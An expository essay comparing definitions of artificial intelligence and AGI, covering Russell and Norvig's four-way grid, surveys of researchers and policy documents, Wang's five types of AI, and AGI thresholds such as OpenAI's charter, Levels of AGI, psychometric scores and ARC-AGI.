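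Sweeney assumed that a textbook cites work representative of the field. That is doubtful here, because Russell and Norvig organised their book around rational agents and say that they leave real cognitive science to other books. Sweeney also found that textbooks published a few years apart shared few references, so a different textbook might have given a different result. The 99 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of what Russell and Norvig cover than of what all AI researchers were doing.

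Sweeney thought that the gap between the work people expect and the work researchers do made progress hard to measure. Programs with superior behaviour did not extend easily to many tasks, while programs modelled on people were not always correct or fast. Sweeney's own definition, on a web page called *What is artificial intelligence?*, is of the human type because it describes machines whose responses are "consistent with traditional responses from humans".

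### What researchers and policy documents say

In 2019, Krafft and colleagues ran two surveys of AI researchers, one with 98 participants and the other with 86, recruited mainly through mailing lists. They changed two of the grid's labels, using "ideal" for "rational" and "behaving" for "acting".

In the survey of 98, 18 respondents chose to write their own definition of AI. Two of the investigators coded these definitions and placed 13 (72 per cent) on the ideal side. Eighteen volunteers are a weak basis for claims about the field, so everyone in the survey of 86 saw one example definition for each cell and was asked which they preferred. An ideal definition was the choice of 65 per cent, and 66 per cent chose ideal thinking or behaviour as the characteristic that matters most. Krafft and colleagues repeated both surveys with 108 and 44 researchers, recruited through social media and colleagues,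 and the written definitions again favoured the ideal side.

They then coded policy and ethics documents published between 2017 and 2019 by governments, companies and other organisations. They count 40 documents, or 39 without the duplicate mentioned earlier. Fifteen (38 per cent) made recommendations about AI without defining it. About two dozen contained a definition, and 57 per cent of these definitions (13 or 14) emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. A committee of the UK House of Commons, for instance, described software meant "to simulate elements of human behaviour such as learning, reasoning and classification".

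Dahlke (2024), in *A.I. go by many names*, reached a different result with a much smaller set. Dahlke classed four of five official definitions as rationalistic, including those of the OECD and the European Commission's proposed AI Act, and one, from British guidance on explaining AI decisions, as humanistic. Most of Dahlke's examples come from laws, proposed laws or intergovernmental agreements, whereas Krafft and colleagues used an inventory of ethics guidelines. Guideline writers may be freer to explain AI by comparing it with people because nobody has to enforce their wording. Neither set is large enough to establish which kind of definition policymakers in general prefer.

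The survey of 98 researchers also included a test that did not depend on definitions. Respondents read short descriptions of six technologies and rated how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that each was based on AI.

| Technology | Researchers who agreed at least somewhat |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Automated licence plate readers | 80% |
| Software that compares a suspect's picture with police booking photos | 74% |
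| Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared cameras | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

Researchers agreed more about these cases than about wording. Including binoculars overstates the agreement, since hardly anyone would call them AI, but the average majority on the other five cases is still about 79 per cent, compared with 65 to 72 per cent for the ideal side of the grid. Apparently, people can share a rough sense of what counts as AI and still describe it differently.

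The result for the Roomba is harder to explain. The Roomba senses obstacles and dirt, moves by itself and pursues the goal of a clean floor, so it fits a definition of AI as goal-directed action very well. Most researchers preferred definitions of the rational type, but 40 per cent did not agree that the Roomba was AI. Those who did not agree may have had an unstated requirement, such as learning. The description of Siri included the software's adaptation to its users, while the description of the Roomba covered only sensors and movement.

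### How well the grid sorts definitions

The two people who coded the 18 written definitions initially agreed on only ten of them (56 per cent) and settled the other eight by discussion. If they disagreed only about thinking and acting, the finding that researchers favour ideal definitions would be unaffected, but Krafft and colleagues do not report which cells the coders disagreed about. They report 95 per cent agreement for the policy documents, but this is much weaker than it sounds, because three people coded those documents and the figure counts every case in which at least two of them agreed. Three people choosing among four cells at random would meet that standard 62.5 per cent of the time, while two people would agree only 25 per cent of the time.

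To avoid relying on their own judgement, Krafft and colleagues also counted the definitions that contain the word "human". They found it in 28 per cent of the researchers' definitions and 62 per cent of those in policy documents. This supports their main result, but the word does not reliably show where a definition belongs in the grid. Only one of Russell and Norvig's four definitions on the human side contains it. Kurzweil and another pair of authors wrote "people" instead, and Haugeland used neither word. The count can also include definitions that make no comparison with humans, such as the OECD definition that Krafft and colleagues recommend, which refers to "human-defined objectives".

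Russell and Norvig's own examples are also hard to place. None of the four definitions on the rational side mentions rationality or an ideal, so the coder has to infer one. Patrick Winston's, which they put under thinking rationally, covers both thought and action, since it refers to computations that make it possible "to perceive, reason, and act". Krafft and colleagues use Google's description of AI as "computer programming that learns and adapts" as an example of ideal thought. They define ideal thought as following idealised rules of inference, which the coder again has to infer because Google does not mention them.

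Some authors have also written different definitions that fall on different sides of the grid. Nilsson's 1971 definition, quoted earlier, referred to tasks that normally require human intelligence, while his 1998 definition in the table does not mention people. In their 1955 proposal, McCarthy and colleagues described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. By 2007, McCarthy was defining intelligence in terms of achieving goals. The grid can be used to classify each definition, but it would be a mistake to use it to divide researchers into camps.

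Another difficulty is that the human standard combines two demands. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which uses processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) makes the same distinction and adds that a system can reach human-like judgements through entirely non-human internal representations.

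Playing chess takes intelligence when people do it, so Stockfish meets Kurzweil's definition, although it does not play like a person. The other definition in the acting humanly cell, by Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight, describes AI as making computers do things "at which, at the moment, people are better". Under this definition, work on strong chess engines stopped being AI once computers overtook people, and *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) objects to the definition because it shifts in this way. The cell's two definitions therefore classify Stockfish differently, and neither requires the resemblance to human play that Maia's developers wanted. Wang separates some of these requirements by sorting definitions into five types, according to the respect in which a machine should resemble a mind.

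The human standard is also incomplete unless it specifies which humans. Maia-2 has to divide chess players into eleven rating categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, because beginners and experts play different moves in the same position.

Rationality has a similar gap, because an action can be right only in relation to a goal. In chess, the rules set the goal. Russell and Norvig's fourth edition gives the counterexample of a self-driving car, which would never leave the garage if its only goal were safety. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable to reach a destination. A definition that requires rational action without saying who sets the goal leaves this decision open.

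If people can choose any goal for a system, the human and rational standards become harder to tell apart. Maia-2 is designed to predict human moves, so by that standard its best move is the one a person would play, even if it loses the game. It therefore acts humanly and rationally at the same time. The grid still reflects a real difference between Maia and Stockfish, but that difference is in what their developers wanted them to achieve.

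Russell and Norvig admit that perfect rationality would take too much computation in complex environments, and treat it as a starting point for analysis. In practice, the ideal standard is often the best program available. *ChessArena*, for example, judges moves by what Stockfish finds when it searches to a set depth.

### The grid as a definition

Some organisations have used the grid to define AI, although Russell and Norvig did not design it for that purpose. Krafft and colleagues found that in 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, defined AI as systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally.

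In the same year, the US Congress passed a defence act with the first definition of AI in federal law. One of the definition's five alternatives covers systems designed "to think or act like a human", and another covers systems designed "to act rationally". The act does not mention thinking rationally. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for people who draft laws, traces the reference to acting rationally to Russell and Norvig.

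Such a list is very broad because a system has to satisfy only one item. This was useful to the Department of Defense, which wanted one term for many programmes and budgets. However, Cavello and colleagues warn that the definition could include ordinary automation. They also warn that most current AI systems meet several of the alternatives at once, so it may be unclear which one applies to a borderline case. When Congress defined AI again in a 2020 act, it dropped the comparison with humans.

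### Dahlke's objection: social purpose

Dahlke combines thinking and acting and keeps only the contrast between rationalistic and humanistic definitions. Dahlke objects that common definitions concentrate on technical properties and neglect what the technology is for, relying on an older definition of technology as knowledge of how to fulfil human purposes reproducibly. A light bulb's goal is to emit light, but its purpose is to light places where people are. Similarly, Stockfish's goal is to win at chess, but its purpose for a player studying a lost game is to help them learn from mistakes.

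The objection applies mainly to rationalistic definitions, which give a machine a goal but do not explain why anyone would want it achieved. Dahlke thinks humanistic definitions come closer, because they refer to people's expectations and so lead to the question of why intelligent behaviour is desirable. But they do not answer that question. Kurzweil's definition, for example, compares machines with people without mentioning any benefit to people.

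Dahlke also thinks rationalistic definitions are too broad. A program that fits a straight line to data takes in information from its environment, minimises an error and improves with more data, so it could count as AI under them. Dahlke would exclude it because it only adjusts a model that someone else specified and learns no concepts of its own. Dahlke therefore proposes defining AI as digital systems that process inputs, infer concepts and generate outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. Their expected purpose is to automate human labour, augment human intelligence, or both.

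Stating a purpose is useful in research on how AI affects work, which is Dahlke's subject, but the proposal has problems as a general definition. Dahlke's essay counts expert systems as AI, but these follow rules that people have written and do not infer concepts. Requiring a purpose also makes whether a program counts as AI depend on who is using it. When someone plays against Maia for fun, the program neither replaces labour nor obviously augments anyone's intelligence, but a chess teacher might use the same program. It would be simpler to record purpose separately, as a fact about how people use a system.

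### Are human-like definitions about the future?

Krafft and colleagues use their results to argue that definitions emphasising human-like capabilities apply best to hypothetical technology, so officials who adopt them may worry about the future and neglect systems already in use. In their survey, 82 per cent of researchers agreed that economic inequality was a relevant issue for AI, and 83 per cent agreed that oppression and discrimination were. Only 42 per cent agreed about existential threats, which Krafft and colleagues associate with human-like AI.

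They linked wording to hypothetical technology by judgement in 2020, and did not use their surveys to test which of the six technologies a human-like definition would include. The judgement was reasonable when Siri was the most human-like example on their list. The link no longer holds for general-purpose language models, which now hold conversations, write software and answer questions on a huge range of subjects. The House of Commons committee's phrase about simulating learning, reasoning and classification describes these systems well.

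Definitions of AI that refer to humans differ in how far they point to the future. Licence plate readers meet Kurzweil's definition, and already did in 2020, because people need some intelligence to read a plate and find it in a list. Rich and Knight's definition always points to the future because it excludes everything that computers already do better than people.

The worry about neglected systems is still justified. In earlier research in Seattle by three of the same investigators, city employees did not regard license plate readers or photo comparison software as AI, although most of the researchers surveyed later did. Defining AI by its resemblance to people gives those employees no reason to change their minds. Now that conversational systems are common, they may be even less likely to think of a roadside camera as AI.

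## Five ways a machine can be like a mind: Wang's classification

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, separates the demands that the human side of the four-way grid combines. He published his five-type classification in 2008 and restated it in 2019 as a way to sort working definitions, since each type gives researchers a different goal.

### Percepts, states and actions

Wang describes both people and computers by their sequences of percepts (P), internal states (S) and actions (A) over some period. He writes a human as H = ⟨P_H, S_H, A_H⟩ and a computer as C = ⟨P_C, S_C, A_C⟩. If someone reads "7 × 8" and writes "56", the percept is the written problem, the action is writing the answer, and the states are whatever happens in that person's head in between. A pocket calculator also has percepts (key presses), states and actions.

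A working definition of AI then states what makes C similar to H. Lower-case letters in the table stand for single percepts or actions at a moment i or j.

| Type | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Structure-AI | P_C ≈ P_H, S_C ≈ S_H, A_C ≈ A_H | Given similar input, the computer goes through states like a brain's and produces similar output |
| Behavior-AI | P_C ≈ P_H, A_C ≈ A_H | The streams of input and output are similar, whatever happens inside |
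| Capability-AI | For some i and j: p_C(i) ≈ p_H(j), a_C(i) ≈ a_H(j) | The computer gives a similar solution to a similar problem |
| Function-AI | For some i and j: a_C(i) = f_C(p_C(i)), a_H(j) = f_H(p_H(j)), f_C ≈ f_H | The computer gets from problems to solutions by a similar mapping, even if the particular problems differ |
| Principle-AI | A_C = F_C(P_C), A_H = F_H(P_H), F_C ≈ F_H | The computer's whole experience determines its whole behaviour in a similar way |

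The principle F covers more than the function f. In chess, f takes a position and gives a move. F takes everything the player has ever seen, so it also covers how the player's choices change after ten losses with the same opening.

Wang does not define the sign ≈ beyond saying that C and H may be similar or even identical, so the symbols show what to compare but not how close the match has to be. The conditions are also broad enough that the calculator meets the one for Capability-AI by displaying 56, although Wang notes that most people do not consider an arithmetic program intelligent. To exclude it, a supporter of Capability-AI has to add a list of problems that require intelligence. Function-AI similarly needs a list of functions, and Principle-AI needs a statement of the principle.

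### The case for each type and against it

The case for Structure-AI is that everyone agrees human brains produce intelligence, so a faithful copy of one looks like the most reliable way to reproduce it. The neuroscientists Reeke and Edelman took this view to an extreme in 1988 when they wrote that "the ultimate goals of AI and neuroscience are quite similar". Brain-modelling projects such as Blue Brain belong to this type, but ordinary artificial neural networks do not, because their designers borrow ideas from the brain without judging the result by how closely it resembles one. Wang's main objection is that the definition fails his similarity requirement, because it excludes non-human intelligence. He thinks that if copying the brain turned out to be the only way to get intelligence, AI would be an ill-conceived concept and researchers should talk about brain emulation instead.

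The best-known standard for Behavior-AI is the Turing test. Poole and Mackworth (2023) argue in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* that, although a tsunami made with computer graphics is fake, intelligence cannot be faked, because an agent that behaves intelligently is intelligent. This is a good reason to judge a machine by its behaviour, but it does not justify Behavior-AI's further requirement that the machine behave like a person. Human behaviour reflects human bodies, evolution and culture as well as intelligence, so an intelligent extraterrestrial would probably fail the test. Wang recognises a milder version, in which researchers only check a program against psychological data. An example is ACT-R, a long-running computer model of human cognition whose users compare its results with those of people on the same tasks.

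Minsky's "ability to solve hard problems" is a Capability-AI definition. It suits anyone who wants useful machines, and people judge one another by the problems they can solve. Wang gives the Go program AlphaGo as an example in his online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026). It is hard to say which problems require intelligence. Hayes and Ford accepted that all problems do, and in 1995 they counted every part of computer science as AI, but this makes "AI" just another word for computing. A list of problems that only people can solve would shrink each time a machine solved one, as under Raphael's definition.

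Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, raises a different objection, that Capability-AI seems to limit research to matching human performance. Whether it does depends on what counts as a solution. If the problem is to win a game of Go, AlphaGo and a human champion produce similar solutions, because both win. If the problem is to choose a move, a better move than any person would find is not similar to a human's, so it absurdly counts against AlphaGo. Replacing "similar to" in the definition with "at least as good as" would solve this.

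Most AI textbooks follow Function-AI, with separate chapters on searching, reasoning, learning, planning and so on. Rapaport, replying to Wang in 2020, defends a definition of this type, in which AI is "computational cognition", the branch of computer science that tries to understand cognition computationally. He lists some fifteen mental states and processes that cognition includes. The approach lets researchers isolate one function, devise an algorithm for it and demonstrate that the algorithm works. But Wang objects that functions developed on incompatible assumptions are hard to combine. Isolating a function can also change it. For example, researchers commonly specify learning as an algorithm that turns training data into a model, which is narrower than what people do when they learn.

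Rapaport answers that separate modules with a central coordinator might be enough, and that fragmentation has not seriously held back mathematics or physics. The comparison is more useful for judging whether AI can flourish as a field than whether it can build a single thinking machine, because nobody needs number theory and geometry to run together in one device.

Supporters of Principle-AI regard intelligence as a form of rationality that a single theory could explain. Wang's examples are AIXI and NARS. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximises its expected reward, and NARS is a reasoning system that Wang based on his own working definition of intelligence. A successful principle would apply to people, animals and machines, and it would explain many mental phenomena. Critics call this ambition "physics envy" because they think intelligence is too varied for one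 neat theory. Wang concedes that most people will stay unconvinced until a system built on such a principle is widely acknowledged as intelligent.

Placing real projects in these categories takes some judgement. Wang's article cites a 1990 work by the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell both among models of human behaviour and among attempts to organise functions. Wang's web page lists Soar, a system Newell helped create, under function.

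### Two programs under the five conditions

In the puzzle SEND + MORE = MONEY, each letter stands for a different digit and no number begins with zero. A program can solve it by trying all 1,814,400 ways to give the eight letters different digits, and it finds that only 9567 + 1085 = 10652 works. A person would more likely start by noticing that M must be 1, because two four-digit numbers cannot add up to 20,000.

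The other case is a large language model. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of these models, developers train them on massive collections of text to estimate the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one), given the text before it.

| Type | Exhaustive puzzle program | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Structure-AI | No | No |
| Behavior-AI | Open: how long does the comparison last? | Open: does training count as experience? |
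| Capability-AI | Yes | Yes |
| Function-AI | Open: does a function include its method? | Open: does a function include its method? |
| Principle-AI | Open: which principle? | Open: which principle? |

The plain answers follow from Wang's conditions under any ordinary reading of "similar", and they are the same for both programs. Hardly anyone would call the two programs equally intelligent, so the difference between them must come from the entries marked "open" or from a list of problems that the conditions do not supply.

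Neither program goes through states anything like a brain's, and both produce solutions that people also produce. Yet according to Wang, people do not usually regard checking every possibility as intelligent, even when it works perfectly. Legg and Hutter raise a similar doubt in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), noting that even chess can largely be reduced to brute-force search. A supporter of Capability-AI can accept the puzzle program as intelligent or take the puzzle off the list, but cannot object to the program's method, because the condition covers only problems and solutions.

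Under Behavior-AI, the puzzle program matches a person if the comparison covers one puzzle and its final answer. The match would fail over a whole evening, because a person would make mistakes, get bored and talk about something else. Wang puts ChatGPT under this type in *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. That seems right within a conversation, where the messages going in and out resemble a person's. If training counts as experience, P_C ≈ P_H fails, and Wang remarks that no human learns a language from statistics on that scale. He adds that human trainers then reward or punish the model's replies, partly to make them suit its position as a program. A chatbot that tells users it is a program behaves less like a person than one that only continues human text.

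Whether a program qualifies as Function-AI depends on what f includes. The puzzle program and a careful human solver map the same puzzles to the same answers, but they use different methods. The same ambiguity affects current evaluations of language models. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) sorts these evaluations into 14 cognitive domains. It defines metacognition, for example, by observable knowledge, monitoring and regulation of cognition, so a model could count as metacognitive because of its performance.

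Wang wants more than performance, and in a 2025 talk, *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*, he said that language models can solve many reasoning problems without a "reasoning mechanism". A logical reasoner has a built-in procedure for deriving Q from P and "if P then Q". A language model can learn the same rule, but Wang thinks it will treat the rule as another statement about the world. This may be a sound criticism of language models, but it concerns their mechanism, and his condition for Function-AI compares only mappings.

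One argument in his essay on ChatGPT does concern the mapping. Valid reasoning depends on the form of the premises, not their subject, yet ChatGPT reasoned well in some cases and confusedly in others, often depending on how much training data it had. This is evidence that f_C differs from logic, but not necessarily that it differs from f_H, because people depart from logic too. Wang's slides mention the Wason selection task, in which most people choose the wrong cards when testing an "if–then" rule. He also noted in the talk that each new model usually fixes some failures of the previous one, so evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly.

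Under Principle-AI, the answer depends on the principle. If the puzzle program keeps nothing from one puzzle to the next, its behaviour never depends on past experience, so it fails any principle that involves learning. It fully satisfies the principle of examining every option and picking the best, which Wang says is basically what AIXI does. A language model's reply depends on the whole conversation so far, which at least has the form of F. Someone who thinks the brain works mainly by prediction might see a human principle in this. Wang does not, because a language model's primary goal is to speak like a person, whereas he thinks an intelligent system uses language to complete its own current task.

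### Views of a mountain, or roads to Rome

Wang argues that each type of definition describes the whole human mind from one point of view, and that generalising from each description leads to a different concept of intelligence. He compares this to a poem by Su Shi (1037–1101) about Mount Lu, which looks like a range from one direction and a cliff from another. Both are views of the whole mountain, so they cannot be joined together to make one. Wang therefore disagrees with the many researchers who assume that these approaches are different roads to Rome and will all arrive at the same intelligence. He also disagrees with those who compare researchers to the blind men in the parable, each of whom touches one part of an elephant, and expect to assemble the parts later.

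These goals call for different designs. A Behavior-AI system asked to multiply two eight-digit numbers should take a while and sometimes get the answer wrong, whereas a Capability-AI system should be quick and correct. A capable program could imitate human mistakes, but its developers would have to add a model of human error that doesn't help it solve problems. Stuart Shapiro drew a related distinction in 1992, which Rapaport endorses. AI as engineering uses any method that works, AI as computational psychology builds models of human cognition, and AI as computational philosophy investigates whether cognition in general is computable. The puzzle program would be a poor psychological model even if it were good engineering.

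Wang specifically rejects the idea that brain modelling is the most fundamental approach and would also achieve the goals of the others. Human behaviour depends on a body and a lifetime of experience as well as a brain, so an accurate brain model need not behave like a person. His own symbols seem to contradict this. Removing S_C ≈ S_H from the condition for Structure-AI leaves exactly the condition for Behavior-AI, so any system that meets the first condition must also meet the second. The explanation is probably that his wording requires brain-like states only when the computer and the brain receive similar input. A simulated brain without a human life never receives that input, so it could be a perfect model and still not behave like any person.

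The five conditions are logically compatible, since every human being trivially meets all of them. Wang's statement that one computer system cannot satisfy all five to the same extent is best read as a claim about the machines people can actually build. He allows a project to have several goals, as long as one is primary and settles conflicts between them.

*Structuralism? Functionalism? Behaviorism? Or mechanism?* disputes even that. It treats structure, function and behaviour as "windows" on a common mechanism by which intelligence forms, and recommends working on that mechanism directly. In Wang's terms, this is a version of Principle-AI, with the added claim that success will carry over to what the other approaches can do. Stone accepts that working definitions differ but denies that this divides AI into separate fields, and favours a "big tent" in which many goals coexist. He and Wang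 disagree mostly about how to organise research, which leaves open whether progress towards one goal brings the others closer.

The practical evidence on that point is mixed. Chess and Go programs became very capable without acquiring a broad range of human functions. AIXI is a precise principle, but it is uncomputable, so nobody can run it as specified. NARS offers some evidence on the other side. Wang reports that it reproduces several human biases as consequences of its principle, although he was not trying to imitate human behaviour.

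Large language models are the strongest case of success at one goal carrying over to another. Developers began by training them to continue human text, a Behavior-AI goal in Wang's classification, and obtained systems that solve problems in many fields. *LLMs4All* describes abilities that appear only in larger models and that researchers often cannot predict from smaller ones. Wang wrote that ChatGPT "does not solve problems, but summarizes people's solutions to problems". Even if that is true, it would not count against ChatGPT under Capability-AI, where only the solution matters. Some of the models' success also comes from reinforcement learning and search, which developers added later.

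This is compatible with Wang's claim in the 2019 article that progress on one goal need not mean progress on another. It is harder to reconcile with the stronger statement on his web page that the best way to achieve one goal "is usually not a good choice for the others".

### Where Wang's types and the grid part ways

Wang quotes definitions by Minsky, McCarthy, and Newell and Simon as influences on mainstream AI. The table sorts them by both classifications, along with an earlier definition by Minsky that Rapaport quotes. Wang uses Minsky's 1985 definition to illustrate Capability-AI, but the other placements are open to argument.

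| Definition | Wang's type | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky (1968): "making machines do things that would require intelligence if done by men" | Capability | Acting humanly |
| Minsky (1985): "the ability to solve hard problems" | Capability | Acting rationally |
| McCarthy (1988): methods of achieving goals with complex information, similar for "human, a Martian, or a computer program" | Principle | Acting rationally |
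| Newell and Simon (1976): behaviour suited to the system's ends and adaptive to its environment, with the same scope as human action | Principle | Acting, by both standards |

Rapaport points out that Minsky could have left out "if done by men". Without those words, the 1968 definition would no longer use a human standard, so it would move to the other side of the grid. Its type in Wang's classification would stay the same, because it would still be about what machines can do.

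Minsky's later definition and McCarthy's share a cell in the grid, but a research team would do different work depending on which one it adopted. The exhaustive puzzle program satisfies Minsky's definition if the puzzle is hard enough. McCarthy is interested in methods that suit a kind of situation regardless of who is solving the problem, so his definition fits Principle-AI. It could instead go under Function-AI if "methods" means a set of separate techniques.

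Newell and Simon's definition is hard to place in the grid because it uses people to set the scope of intelligence but the system's own goals to judge success. Anyone classifying it has to decide which matters more. Wang's classification avoids this choice because all five types compare a machine with a human.

That same feature makes AIXI an awkward example of Principle-AI, the type Wang uses it to illustrate. The condition for Principle-AI is F_C ≈ F_H, so the machine's principle has to resemble the one that people follow. Read strictly, AIXI fails this condition because it assumes unlimited computing resources, which no person has. Wang criticises it for this assumption. In the grid, AIXI fits easily under acting rationally, because Russell and Norvig's rational standard requires no resemblance to people.

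## Definitions of artificial general intelligence, sorted by what they measure

The four-way grid and Wang's types sort definitions by what a machine should resemble. A definition of AGI also needs a threshold, because companies and commentators announce that AI has reached AGI. Aguilera Briones therefore sorts these definitions by their unit of achievement, or what each counts as success. The units are task performance, economic substitution, position on a scale of capability, a psychometric profile, and efficiency in learning new skills. A sixth position is not to set a threshold.

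The collection is small and hand-picked. Each definition had to be precise enough to show what it measures and come from a named author, laboratory or standards body. It also had to appear in a peer-reviewed publication or technical report, or be the working position of an influential organisation.

### Task performance and economic value

Under a task performance definition, a system is AGI if it matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones found no single text to represent this family of definitions, and so wrote this one from recurring formulations. People who say that AGI is already here often have something like this in mind, and they consider a program that produces expert work across many paid occupations to be enough. The weakness is that the definition doesn't specify which tasks to test or which people to compare the system with, so anyone who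 claims that a system is AGI can choose both.

Economic definitions measure AGI by the work it can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the charter unchanged since at least March 2019. One argument for this approach is that AGI matters to society largely because of its effect on work. Critics can object that economic value is not a cognitive ability, since a firm may replace a worker with a program because the program is cheap, and people do a great deal of thinking that nobody pays for. The charter also doesn't specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations, or whether physical work counts.

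Small changes in the wording of an economic definition can greatly change forecasts of when AI will meet it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), a survey cited by Aguilera Briones, AI researchers gave even odds that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also gave even odds for the full automation of labour, but only by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so at least part of that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

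### A scale of levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, replace the single threshold with a scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They rate a system separately on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Level 0 is no AI. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, a "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

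Each level applies to both narrow and general systems. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the entry for Virtuoso, which lists Deep Blue and AlphaGo as narrow examples and gives no general example. Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models of the time at Emerging AGI. They thought the next level, Competent AGI, best matched what most people had previously meant by AGI. They grade autonomy separately, so a system can reach a high level without acting independently.

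This scheme can record progress without a yes-or-no verdict, but somebody still has to choose the tests. Morris and colleagues describe what a good set of tests would need but do not supply one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up by researchers at Google, proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match, which brings their approach closer to the psychometric family.

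Position on a scale is probably not a separate unit of achievement. Morris and colleagues measure task performance against people, as the first family does, and differ mainly in reporting a level. Aguilera Briones in effect accepts this when he tries out a different grouping, in which definitions based on task performance, economic substitution and levels all measure output, while psychometric and learning definitions measure the capacity behind it. The original classification is still useful because five levels can provide information that a single threshold cannot.

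### A psychometric profile

Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many mental tests vary together. They adapt human tests to AI, award up to ten points in each domain, and count a total of 100 as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
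| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models come from OpenAI. GPT-5 gained 30 points and got full marks in mathematics, but both models scored zero for storing new information in long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5's total as 58, although the ten scores add up to 57.

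Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with 90 per cent for speed and nothing for memory storage would earn nine points towards AGI from speed alone, and Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent. This is a good objection to reading 57 as "more than halfway to AGI", but it doesn't affect the threshold, because a system can reach 100 only with full marks in every domain, whatever the weights. The total also depends on how the scores are averaged. The arithmetic mean used here lets strong domains make up for weak ones, whereas a geometric mean would give GPT-5 zero.

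A harder problem is that a test may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. Psychologists have checked their tests on people for a century, but Aguilera Briones points out that this does not establish what a score means for a language model. Repeating a long list of numbers after hearing it once shows something about a person's memory, but it is a different task for a model that still has the list in its input.

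### Learning new skills

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, rejects skill as the thing to measure. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), his paper on the subject, defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. The measure has to take account of three things:

- priors, which are what the system knows before it starts
- experience, which is how much practice or data it gets
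- generalisation difficulty, which is how far the tasks differ from what it has already met

Suppose two programs begin with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the one that needed ten games is more intelligent. Chollet controls for experience because, with enough data, developers can make a system skilled at almost any task even if it generalises badly.

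This definition measures intelligence in degrees but sets no threshold for AGI. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, sets one in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which defines AGI as a system that can learn anything people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do.

ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that the AI system being tested has not seen before. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts the system in a turn-based game without giving it the rules or the goal. The system has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what the goal is, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, and ARC Prize compares how many actions people and AI systems need.

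The obvious criticism is that these tests may measure a talent for abstract puzzles rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize's defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them must lack something important. That explains why failure is informative, but it gives less reason to think a system that passes can learn everything people can.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that disagreements about AGI are partly about which abilities and futures are worth pursuing. They think a single shared definition is neither available nor desirable, so they offer no threshold by which a test could show that a system is or isn't AGI.

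### An invented claim and its verdicts

Aguilera Briones rated a representative definition from each family as high, partial or low on five criteria, to find out which could settle a public dispute. The criteria were whether the definition can serve as a test, requires breadth, states the role of autonomy, specifies the comparison group, and keeps a stable meaning over time. The psychometric and learning definitions scored highest, each with three high ratings and two partial ones. *Levels of AGI* received two high and three partial ratings, and OpenAI's charter was rated partial on all five criteria. The task performance definition was rated partial as a test and low on everything else. This is not very surprising, since Aguilera Briones wrote that definition and left "human" unspecified. A task performance definition that named its tasks and comparison group in advance would score higher.

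The demonstration then applies the families to a claim that Aguilera Briones also composed, based on arguments common between 2023 and 2025. The claim is that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

The claim can succeed under the task performance definition if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. It fails under the psychometric definition because the systems had serious gaps in memory, and under the learning definition because the best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition scored only 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. *Levels of AGI* rates the systems "Emerging". The claim can't be settled under the charter's definition without evidence that AI can replace workers across most of the economy, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues decline to judge it.

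The claim relies heavily on the phrase "well-educated adult." Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison but require a system to match the adult in every domain, whereas the claim covers only the tasks on which AI does well. Someone could defend that choice by arguing that a system that does most of what educated people are paid to do doesn't also need a human-like memory. Aguilera Briones accepts this argument as legitimate, but it is a case for one definition over another, and its supporters should make it openly.

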